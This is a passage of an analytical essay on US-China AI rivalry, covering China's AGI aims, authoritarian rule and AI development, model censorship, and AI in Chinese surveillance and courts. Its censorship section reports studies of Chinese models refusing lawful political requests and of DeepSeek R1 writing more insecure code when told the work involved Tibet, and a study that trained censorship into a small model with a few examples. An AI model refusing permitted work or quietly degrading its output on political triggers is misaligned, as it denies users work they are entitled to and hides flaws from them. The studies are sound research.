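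The best-known sceptic is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He denies that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first in the belief that the winner will dominate everyone else, but not that the two countries compete.

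He and the independent researcher Kristy Loke set out the evidence in The Wire China in 2025. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close or that current methods could reach it, and the top leaders had not made it a national target. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In April 2025, Beijing passed a law promising private companies stronger protection. By contrast, a US congressional commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024.

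Other sources support parts of this. According to Transformer, Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute. Rendall and colleagues see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Most advocates of the belief that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate are American. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief the "dominance doctrine" and illustrates it mainly with statements by people such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

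Spending figures seem to support the same conclusion, but they are weak evidence about aims. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and in April 2026 the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion that year. Chan attributes China's different approach partly to shortages of chips and capital, and a company that cannot buy more chips will spend less whatever its aims.

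Beijing's handling of chips is more revealing. Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make China largely self-sufficient in semiconductors, so the leadership knows how to run a crash programme and has chosen to do so for chips. It also delayed purchases of Nvidia's H200, although Chinese companies wanted the chips. It would hardly have done that if it expected AGI to decide the rivalry within two or three years, but it might have if it expected AGI in the 2030s, because it would then want a chip supply that Washington could not cut off. The evidence therefore counts heavily against a sprint to AGI but not against a slower pursuit.

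Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also cite China's support for open-weight models and its new AI safety association, but this evidence is weaker. A country that wanted to catch up could do both, since publishing models attracts developers and a safety association takes little to set up.

### What the sceptics leave open

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote about 2025, and aims can change quickly. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players, and a year later China had a national AI plan. Thompson, who interviewed a dozen specialists in September 2026, found that the old certainty that China wasn't interested in AGI was weakening. Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human intervention. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, warn that it may feel compelled to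 start if the American belief in a race takes hold.

Several Chinese companies already say they want AGI. A leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026 shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed to building it. Moonshot says its goals are AGI and globalisation, and Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe, and admits this makes him an outlier. He adds that they see themselves as fast followers who can build on American safety and security work.

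Liang's remarks deserve more weight than a press release because he was speaking to investors, not the public. But investors like ambition, and a founder's goal becomes national policy only if the state backs it with chips, electricity and money. If AGI began to look close, though, Beijing would already have laboratories that aim to build it.

For some decisions, China's motive hardly matters. Its military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defence, and they can use a model that Moonshot built for office work. An American official protecting a power grid from AI-assisted hacking needs to know how good Chinese models are, whether or not Xi believes in superintelligence. But an official considering an American crash programme, or sabotage of a Chinese one, needs to know China's motive too, because the case for either depends on what Beijing is doing.

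### How Chinese officials and scholars explain it

Chinese leaders say they want AI for development. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called AI a strategic technology that would lead a new round of scientific and industrial change, and did not mention AGI. In the *People's Daily*, the state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan for global AI governance that calls for AI to be safe, reliable, controllable and fair.

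Scholars close to the policy debate tend to attribute the AGI strategy to the United States. An article in China-US Focus traces an American pursuit of leadership in AGI from the Obama years through Trump's executive order of 2019 to the Stargate data-centre project of 2025. But the 2019 order dealt with AI in general, and the article reads an AGI strategy into it much as some Americans do with China's 2017 plan. Some scholars are also interested in cooperation between the two countries. In a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, Xiao Qian argues that safety is where such cooperation still matters.

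Chinese officials are much less trusting of American motives. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing and suppressing China. Some officials and commentators see American calls to slow AI down as part of the same effort, because a freeze agreed while the United States is ahead would make its lead permanent.

An official in Beijing who had read American statements and proposals on AI could reasonably see AI safety and containment as one policy. Biden's officials told Axios that their every move was meant to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States build a clear lead, use some of it to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. In 2024, Amodei described a strategy in which democracies would restrict their rivals' access to chips and offer them the benefits of AI in exchange for political change.

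The suspicion is less convincing when applied to every call to slow down. American laboratories have the most to lose from a pause because they are ahead, and Chinese laboratories would have time to catch up unless the pause bound them too. Many researchers who want a pause fear the technology more than they fear China. Mistrust still has practical effects. Transformer reports that in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant told Samm Sacks that the new American AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

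### The missile gap and the opposite mistake

American analysts have misjudged a secretive rival before. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and many Americans came to believe that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. The National Intelligence Estimates, which give the combined judgement of the American intelligence agencies, changed as follows:

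| Estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Could reach 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Actual number, 1961 | About 4 |

The 1958 figure of 500 was over a hundred times too high. It was an estimate of what Soviet industry could build, but many people treated it as a forecast of what Soviet leaders would build. Those leaders had decided to deploy very few of their first ICBM, which was huge, slow to fuel and easy to attack, and to wait for a better one. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which would receive much of the money for closing the gap, generally gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy did.

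Satellite photographs corrected the count. Analysts can use the same method on data centres, as Epoch AI did at Horinger, but the photographs do not show whether the chips inside are training a frontier model or running a shopping app.

Analysts also could not tell from the small Soviet missile force of 1961 what Moscow would want later. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. The build-up would have surprised an analyst who had learned only that earlier estimates of Soviet missiles were too high.

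In AI, Americans have also made the opposite mistake and underestimated China. The experts RAND consulted in 2023 dismissed the chance of a major Chinese advance little more than a year before DeepSeek released R1. Even after that release, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that DeepSeek's abilities had been over-hyped and that the company was not a threat, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Fourteen months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models.

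Clark was partly right, because DeepSeek's V4 Pro was still well behind on CAISI's tests. RAND's experts could also reply that R1 was a cheaper version of something OpenAI had already done. But a policymaker who concluded from either statement that Chinese laboratories would stay far behind would have been badly wrong. Both episodes are reasons to ask for a range of estimates and the evidence that would change it, and to separate what a rival could do from what it has decided to do.

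### Who gains from each answer

Nearly everyone who describes China's aims to the American public has something to gain from the description.

| Who | The answer that helps them | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| American AI laboratories | China is racing and close behind | Lighter regulation, public support, limits on foreign competitors |
| American chip sellers | China will build its own chips if it cannot buy ours | Permission to sell |
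| Defence contractors and the armed forces | China is arming itself with AI | Contracts and larger budgets |
| Chinese officials and state media | China wants development and cooperation | A weaker case for export controls, and goodwill abroad |

The laboratories have used the argument longest. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, says companies have mainly used talk of an arms race to resist regulation. Lawfare gives the example of a lobbyist in the campaign to block state AI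 laws, who argued that separate state rules would slow the country down in its race with China.

Defence companies have gained too. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal when its head, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His claim cannot be true of total investment, given what American companies spend, though it might be true of some narrower category.

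Nvidia has the opposite interest, and would argue against export controls whether or not Beijing wanted AGI. The company calls the controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology. David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI adviser, took a similar view and argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips.

Anthropic would profit from tighter chip controls, but that interest does not make its claims false, and Chinese developers do say that they are short of chips. A better test is whether the speaker's advice would change if the facts did. Clark said in 2025 that DeepSeek was no threat but might become a closer competitor with much more compute, which supported keeping the controls. A year later Anthropic warned that Chinese laboratories were close behind, which supported tightening them. If opposite assessments lead to the same recommendation, the recommendation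 probably rests on something else, which an analyst should identify.

The test also applies to sceptics. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic and also funded think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's China policy. The article's conclusions are somewhat more credible because it criticises those groups, against its funder's apparent interest.

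Sceptical sources also overlap more than they seem to. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the piece in The Wire China and the research paper that Transformer based much of its article on, and Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion. A reader who found the same argument in several of these places might count them as independent sources, when much of the evidence comes from one group of researchers. Claims that China is racing need the same check, since a company's warning can be repeated in a think-tank report and a congressional hearing until people in Washington treat it as common knowledge.

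## Judging what authoritarian rule adds to and takes from AI development

Some Americans explain China's record in AI by saying that the Communist Party can direct money, electricity, data and companies at a goal as no democracy could. Others say that censorship and fear of the state hold Chinese developers back. Both sides tend to assume the political system has these effects without showing it. There is no democratic China to compare, so analysts have to rely on narrower comparisons, such as between Chinese companies that did and did not receive state support.

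### State money, electricity and permission to build

The Chinese state has directed capital into chips for decades, an effort Chan traces to the founding of the chipmakers Hua Hong in the 1990s and SMIC in 2000. In 2014, Beijing set out to lead every major part of the industry by 2030, and in its latest Five-Year Plan it calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the American-led controls. Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of the country's AI chips in 2025. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the advanced lithography machine that China cannot buy, but it is probably years from commercial use.

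These results came slowly, and foreign restrictions make it hard to tell how much of the delay the state caused. Democracies subsidise chips too. Taiwan's government supplied almost half of the starting capital of TSMC in 1987, the year it lifted martial law, and the company became the world's leading chipmaker mostly under elected governments. The US Congress approved about $52 billion for the industry in 2022.

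Chow (2026) reported that Li Cheng of the University of Hong Kong and two co-authors argue that China has clear leads in energy and in applications of AI, and could end American dominance within 10 to 20 years. They attribute much of the fast adoption to cheap open-weight models. Companies in a democracy can also publish such models, so this advantage does not depend on one-party rule. China's spare electricity depends more on the state, which plans the grid and can build a power line across several provinces without years of lawsuits.

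Data centres are a weaker example of authoritarian governments speeding up construction by granting permission quickly, because they can also be built fast in America. Elon Musk's xAI said it built its first one in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days in 2024, and the world's largest AI data centre is also in Tennessee. Chinese local governments have sometimes built too readily. In 2025 Chinese media reported that up to 80 per cent of the country's new computing capacity was unused.

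### What police data did for facial-recognition firms

The best evidence of an advantage comes from the facial-recognition industry. A company that sells software to the Chinese police can train it on police video, and may then reuse the data or the trained algorithm in products for shops and offices. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tested whether this happened by linking 7,837 firms to a database of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and to the official register of new software.

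Beraja and colleagues compared police contractors with one another, because comparing them with all other firms would have been misleading. Firms that won their first police contract in a heavily watched area averaged $35 million in capital, against $5 million for firms that never won a government contract, and would probably have released more software even without the contracts. The researchers called a contract data-rich if the local area had more high-resolution cameras per head than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. The first contract was data-rich for 387 firms and data-scarce for 532. Both groups gained money and official contacts, but the data-rich group had access to more video.

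Their equation for the number of products y that firm i had released by half-year t is

yit = Σ β1T Tit Datai + Σ β2T Tit + αt + γi + εit.

Tit marks how long before or after its first contract the firm is, and Datai is 1 if that contract was data-rich and 0 if it was not. The term αt removes changes that affected all firms in that half-year, γi removes lasting differences between firms, and εit is the error. β2T is then the change around a data-scarce contract, and β1T is the extra change around a data-rich one. After three years the estimates were:

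| Type of software | Extra products after a data-scarce contract | Further products if it was data-rich | Further products relative to output before the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 | 1.9 | 20.2% |
| Government | 5.6 | 2.9 | 51.9% |

The 95 per cent interval for the estimate of 1.9 commercial products is about 0.8 to 2.9. The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts. The result also held when Beijing and Shanghai were excluded, for firms working outside their home province (where political connections should matter less), and after adjusting for contract value and local income. These results are good evidence that access to the data helped.

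The study is much weaker evidence about authoritarian rule. The researchers counted products, not quality or profit, and included no firms from a democracy for comparison. Democratic governments hold valuable data too, and the researchers cite an Amazon contract with Britain's National Health Service as a possible case of the same mechanism. An authoritarian state may collect more video and protect privacy less, but the researchers did not measure how much that adds to AI development.

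The result also does not carry over easily to frontier models, which learn mostly from text and code, though street video might be more useful for robots and vehicles. The facial-recognition industry was unusual even at the time, because *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) found that institutional and technical obstacles hindered data sharing between Chinese agencies and companies in other sectors. *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (2021), an earlier version of the study by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, also modelled the costs. It concluded that a surveillance state's demand for AI may promote growth but can distort innovation and crowd out other uses of resources. The 20 per cent is a gain for certain firms in one industry and should not be quoted as the effect of authoritarian rule on Chinese AI.

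### The power to compel companies

Beijing can order a company to change course with little risk that a court will stop it. It used this power to hold up purchases of Nvidia's H200, which protected Huawei's market.

The Chinese government has also used this power against the country's most successful companies. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest ever. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the regulators the month before. In 2021 the authorities fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it listed in New York, and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

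It is hard to establish how much Beijing's crackdown on its tech giants hurt AI. Alibaba and Tencent had been cutting staff when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the crackdown probably made them more cautious. But Google, which faced no crackdown, was slow to respond to ChatGPT too. Some engineers and investors may also have moved from shopping apps to chips and AI, as Beijing wanted. A hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's chips, so the company belonged to neither the state sector nor the punished giants.

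In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma and DeepSeek's founder, in a public show of support. But investors had seen how quickly policy could change, and a later law promising to protect private companies could not rule out another change.

### Private money, wasted subsidy and researchers' passports

It is tempting to blame the political system for Chinese laboratories' shortage of capital, because investors fear arbitrary action. Stanford University's AI Index gives figures for private investment in AI in 2024, which can be divided by the size of each economy:

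| Country | Private AI investment, 2024 | Investment per $100 of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $109 billion | 37 cents |
| Britain | $4.5 billion | 12 cents |
| China | $9.3 billion | 5 cents |
| Germany | $2.0 billion | 4 cents |
| Japan | $0.9 billion | 2 cents |

China invested far less than the United States but slightly more than Germany and Japan for its size. The figures leave out state funds and large companies' spending on their own data centres. Most rich democracies also trail the United States, so an analyst who compared only the two rivals would blame Chinese politics for a gap that is not unique to China. The crackdown may still have reduced Chinese investment, but a comparison of countries in a single year cannot show whether it did. To find out, an analyst would need to follow Chinese investment before and after 2020 and compare it with similar markets elsewhere.

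Subsidies have produced waste. Hongxin promised a chip factory in Wuhan worth about $20 billion and collapsed without making a chip. In 2022 investigators detained the head of the national chip fund's management company. The state-backed Tsinghua Unigroup defaulted on its debts in 2020, but it had also built up YMTC, now China's leading maker of flash memory. Venture capitalists lose money on most of their companies too, so a list of failures cannot show that a programme was a bad investment. To judge that, an analyst needs the programme's total cost, the value of its successes and an estimate of what private investors would have done with the money.

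China's limits on travel are recent and poorly documented, and no one has measured their effect on research. American newspapers reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had told AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States, and that some DeepSeek staff had handed over their passports. Researchers who can't travel miss conferences and informal conversations, and talented people abroad may hesitate to come home. But the restrictions also keep knowledge in China. Chan reports that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at a leading AI conference in 2022, so the country had a great deal of talent to protect.

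### What censorship costs a Chinese model

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that could incite subversion or separatism. Developers must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launching a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025. The regulator also audits models and checks their answers to political questions.

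The effects are easy to find in the models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the questions, while the foreign models refused at most 2.8 per cent. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics. The Chinese models also gave some false answers. One described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. The Chinese model that refused least was the only one of the four released before the 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, though Pan and Xu say their study cannot prove it.

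In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a sharper test on newer models. They asked for help with lawful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the place. In English, four Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests about China and 24 per cent of otherwise identical requests about a foreign country. Four American models refused 23 per cent of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign country. The gap was therefore 62 points for the Chinese models and 23 for the American ones, which leaves about 39 points associated with a model being Chinese. The Chinese models even refused 54 per cent of requests to mobilise people in support of a government.

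Comparing the two countries' overall refusal rates works less well. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the gap between refusals of political requests and refusals of equally harmful requests of other kinds was larger in Chinese models than in American ones. It was 18 points larger, but chance could easily explain the difference, and it disappeared when they left out two American models.

Other studies also found the censorship selective. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of harmless political requests but only 18 per cent of those involving claims critical of China. Chinese image-reading models slanted their answers towards the official line mainly on sensitive subjects, according to *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026).

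Part of the slant may come from training data, not company policy. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reported that American models also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. Some censorship also happens in the online service, outside the model. Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts in *InfoOps Bench* outright. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found unusual answers on China in DeepSeek's own version of DeepSeek-R1, but a copy hosted by Amazon did not show them.

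None of this shows that censorship makes a model worse at mathematics or programming. The most direct test, *R1dacted* (2025), trained a small model on 1,000 examples of reasoning and mixed in up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan. With 30, the model censored 95.5 per cent of new questions about Taiwan. Its score rose from 42 to 43 per cent on a hard science test and from 17 to 20 on a set of competition problems. On a third test, MATH-500, it fell from 85 to 81, and every censored version did somewhat worse than the uncensored one. But a single censored example lowered the MATH-500 score as much as 30 did, so the drop looks more like a chance high score for the uncensored version than an effect of censorship.

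The censorship spread to other political topics, and the model more often answered science questions without reasoning first. A small model trained on a few examples may react differently from a frontier model that went through a company's full compliance process.

Evidence from larger models supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues tested four Chinese models, and three could correctly label 95 per cent of political criticism as not mobilising anyone, although they often refused to help write it. In NIST's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics. That result rules out a large loss of mathematical ability from the rules but not a small one, because nobody can test the same model without them.

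A model's ordinary work can get worse when a political subject comes up. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19 per cent of the time, and 27.2 per cent when told that it was working for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of 43 per cent, though CrowdStrike, a security company, called it almost 50. The company tested 121 combinations of wording and ran 50 tasks five times with each, which gave 250 answers per combination. A rise of 8 points is only about twice the standard error for 250 answers, and one or two of the 121 combinations would show a rise that large by chance. But CrowdStrike found significant effects for several sensitive terms, so chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern. The cause is unknown, and the company thinks DeepSeek is unlikely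 to have trained the model to write bad code on purpose.

Censorship may also take up developers' staff time and delay their launches. Benchmark scores would not reflect these effects, and public sources do not show how large they are.

### Separating the regime from the country

Comparing China with other countries helps to separate the effects of its politics from those of its size and wealth. Authoritarian rule alone is not enough to produce AI models as good as China's. Russia is authoritarian but has no competitive AI laboratories. The United Arab Emirates is also authoritarian, with a great deal of money and quick official decisions. It has built respectable open-weight models, but they have not matched China's best, and it depends on American chips.

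Democracy alone doesn't bring a country to the frontier of AI. India has about as many people as China and an economy roughly a fifth as large, and its models are well behind. Japan and Germany are rich and have many engineers, yet neither has a laboratory at the frontier. The United States and China, the two leaders in AI, have opposite political systems, but both have a huge home market, large internet companies and many trained researchers. This comparison covers too few countries to rule out a substantial political effect, but it suggests that these shared features matter more.

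The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, so its rule alone cannot explain why Chinese AI was weak in 2000 and strong in 2026. Over that time, incomes rose, universities improved, a large internet industry grew, and particular policies changed. Under the same government, China also leads in some industries, such as solar panels and electric cars, but trails in others, such as jet engines and advanced chips. An analyst who thinks state direction explains the successes has to explain why it worked less well in the other industries.

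Many commentators credit authoritarian control for every Chinese success or blame it for every failure. In 2023 American sceptics predicted that censorship would cripple Chinese chatbots, but three years later a Chinese model ranked third in the world. When DeepSeek released R1, others credited Beijing's planning, although private money had paid for the work. An explanation that fits any result is no help in forecasting, so analysts should write down which results would count against their explanation before the next Chinese model appears.

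### Applying the same test to the United States

Democracy alone does not explain the American lead, since France, Japan and Britain are also democracies and have not matched it. American companies benefit from the world's deepest capital markets, foreign-born researchers, and chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan. Free institutions probably help to attract capital and people.

American politics can also slow or redirect development. Washington reversed its restriction on Nvidia's H20 within months. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new visas for skilled workers, which AI companies use to hire from abroad, and his administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. Local opponents have delayed data centres in several states.

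The two systems differ partly in how such decisions can be challenged. Congress rejected most of the science cut. In early 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction in one of its two cases. Ant Group had no comparable way to resist. But American checks can also protect bad policies and slow good ones, and a young company may not have time for a court case.

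### The net effect

The evidence does not show whether authoritarian rule has helped or hurt Chinese AI overall. Chinese developers have come within three to eight months of the frontier with far less compute but have not moved ahead, which limits how large any net harm or benefit could be. These limits are loose because copying from American laboratories and a large supply of engineers could hide an effect in either direction.

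The effect of authoritarian rule probably depends on the task. State direction is most likely to work when the goal is already known and mainly needs money and patience, as with building power lines or reproducing a machine that a foreign company has already built. It is less suited to choosing among untested ideas, where DeepSeek did well with private money and little official attention. If AI progress comes to depend more on electricity and factories, the Chinese system may become a greater advantage than it has been.

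Concentrated power also makes sudden changes more likely. A few leaders could move most of China's chips to one laboratory, or punish its founder, within weeks. Analysts should therefore forecast a wider range of outcomes for China, but not raise or lower their central estimate merely because China is authoritarian.

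## Judging what AI adds to authoritarian control

AI may do more to strengthen authoritarian rule than authoritarian rule does to advance Chinese AI. Many American analysts care about the lead mainly for this reason. Anthropic ranks the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI "among the greatest threats" to a safe transition, because powerful AI could let a government enforce its rule without depending on people.

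### Why rulers depend on people

The argument has four steps:

1. A ruler needs many people to watch the population, judge who is dangerous and punish them. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff and almost twice as many informants, in a country of 16 million.
2. Those people can refuse, leak or change sides. In October 1989 the security forces in Leipzig held back from firing on about 70,000 marchers, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.
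3. Rulers know this, so they share money and power with their enforcers and avoid giving orders that too many of them would refuse.
4. AI that watched, judged and punished would not refuse, leak or defect, so a ruler who had it could go further than any human police force would.

History supports the first three steps, with exceptions. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Beijing's Tiananmen Square. The Party found other commanders, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

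The fourth step holds only if AI can replace nearly everyone, including the people who carry weapons. A ruler who needed 5,000 enforcers instead of 100,000 could pay them better and choose them more carefully, but each one could also do the ruler more harm.

Only part of this has happened in China:

| Task | Documented by 2026 | Projected for more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Cameras recognise faces, and software flags crowds and tracks phones | AI follows every conversation and works out what people intend |
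| Judging | Software lists suspects and recommends arrests and sentences | AI decides cases with no official involved |
| Censoring | AI removes most banned material, and people handle satire and coded language | AI needs no human reviewers |
| Punishing | Police make the arrests, and some prisons use cameras meant to detect anger | Robots and drones make arrests or fire on crowds |

The best-documented case is Xinjiang, the western region where China detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims from 2017. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, software that combined data from cameras, checkpoints and phones to flag people as suspicious. According to leaked official documents, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for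 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that early versions wrongly classified some people as high-risk, and that police had orders to follow the software without question.

The platform still relied on police officers. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted more than 90,000 advertised security jobs in Xinjiang in the year to mid-2017. The police force was growing rapidly, and it mostly used the software to decide where to send officers. After the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, police in the rest of China used similar methods to identify protesters, including ones who had covered their faces, and then went to their homes to warn them.

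### Facial recognition and protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) measured whether AI repression worked, whereas most accounts describe what governments have bought. It combined news media reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with many of the contracts used in an earlier study of how police data helped facial-recognition firms. The three economists who did that study were among the four who wrote *AI-tocracy*.

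The economists first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture (an area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter.

Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To rule this out, the economists used the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a particular city also has protests, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. An algorithm picked the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather variables, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere that day. Unrest predicted this way raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, so the link is probably causal.

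They then tested whether the technology reduces later unrest. A simple comparison would mislead, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. The economists instead measured how strongly weather that favours protest affected places with different amounts of the technology:

Unrestit = β1 AIi,t−1 + β2 Weatherit + β3 (Weatherit × AIi,t−1) + controls + εit

Unrestit is the unrest in prefecture i in quarter t, AIi,t−1 is the technology its police had bought by the previous quarter, and Weatherit is the unrest predicted from the weather. β2 is the effect of the weather when police have an average amount of the technology, and β3 is the change in that effect when they have one standard deviation more. The estimates were 0.92 and −0.23, so the extra technology cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in the combined stock of facial recognition and high-resolution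 cameras cut it by more than half, while cameras alone made no difference.

The estimate of a quarter is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from almost nothing to about half. Although the weather is close to random, the purchases are not, and police forces that bought more AI may also have been better at preventing protests in other ways. To check this, the economists looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, and found no significant effect. That gives the estimate some support, although the difference between the two results could be due to chance.

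Police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. Facial recognition had therefore begun to replace some enforcers before language models were widely used, though it affected patrols more than the officers who make decisions.

Firms that won their first police contract after a period of high unrest also benefited. They produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore helped fund better technology, which made repression more effective. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. Their evidence also concerns local protests, and a technology that discourages those might do little against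 a national uprising or a split among the leaders.

### Language models in police stations and courts

Facial recognition can identify a person in a picture but cannot assess a case file or a conversation. Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, told the Financial Times that China's older surveillance system was poor at guessing the intentions of people who were not already on a watch list. Local authorities are now fitting millions of old cameras with computer vision and language models, according to *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's investigation.

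Many Chinese police departments announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek's models. They are exploring the models for surveillance and data analysis, but also for writing reports, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. A representative of the speech-recognition company iFlytek said in The New York Times' *China's security state sells an AI dream* that the company's software could infer when a caller was describing a crime indirectly, and that one of its models recognised 202 Chinese dialects.

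In the courts, the most developed example is Shanghai's 206 System, also built by iFlytek. It advises whether to arrest or release suspects, using more than 50 variables, including occupation, assets and credit history. Defence lawyers are not told how it works. Shanghai's prosecutors have since added language models. If a model recommends prosecution or prison and a prosecutor wants to be more lenient, the prosecutor must explain why and file an approval form.

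This rule weakens the human check while keeping a human in the process. A prosecutor who quietly dropped a case used to leave little trace, but now every act of leniency produces a document that a superior can read. AI could therefore make it harder for enforcers to refuse long before it can do their jobs. But it can hardly raise the conviction rate in Chinese courts, which was already 99.7 per cent in 2024.

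The use of AI in censorship is further along. Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of the censoring, and that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship software to smaller companies, which makes it cheaper for them to obey the rules. They also reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still hire people to catch satire and coded speech, keep up with changes in what is politically sensitive, and review posts in Uyghur and Tibetan. The state is paying for models in minority languages because the market for them is too small to interest companies.

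Chinese operations against critics abroad also still need many staff. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described a campaign by Chinese law enforcement that involved at least hundreds of people. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) adds that the campaign used thousands of fake accounts and ran AI models on its own computers. ChatGPT refused a user's request to plan an operation against Japan's prime minister, but the operation apparently went ahead without it, so a refusal by one company's model does little to stop a police force that has other models.

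These reports are good evidence of what Chinese agencies want, but weaker evidence of whether the systems work. Ryan and colleagues point out that officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate, and some of the systems may be little more than marketing. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for their study. Nobody has yet measured the effect of language models on dissent as the economists did for facial recognition.

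### Do surveillance exports change the buyers?

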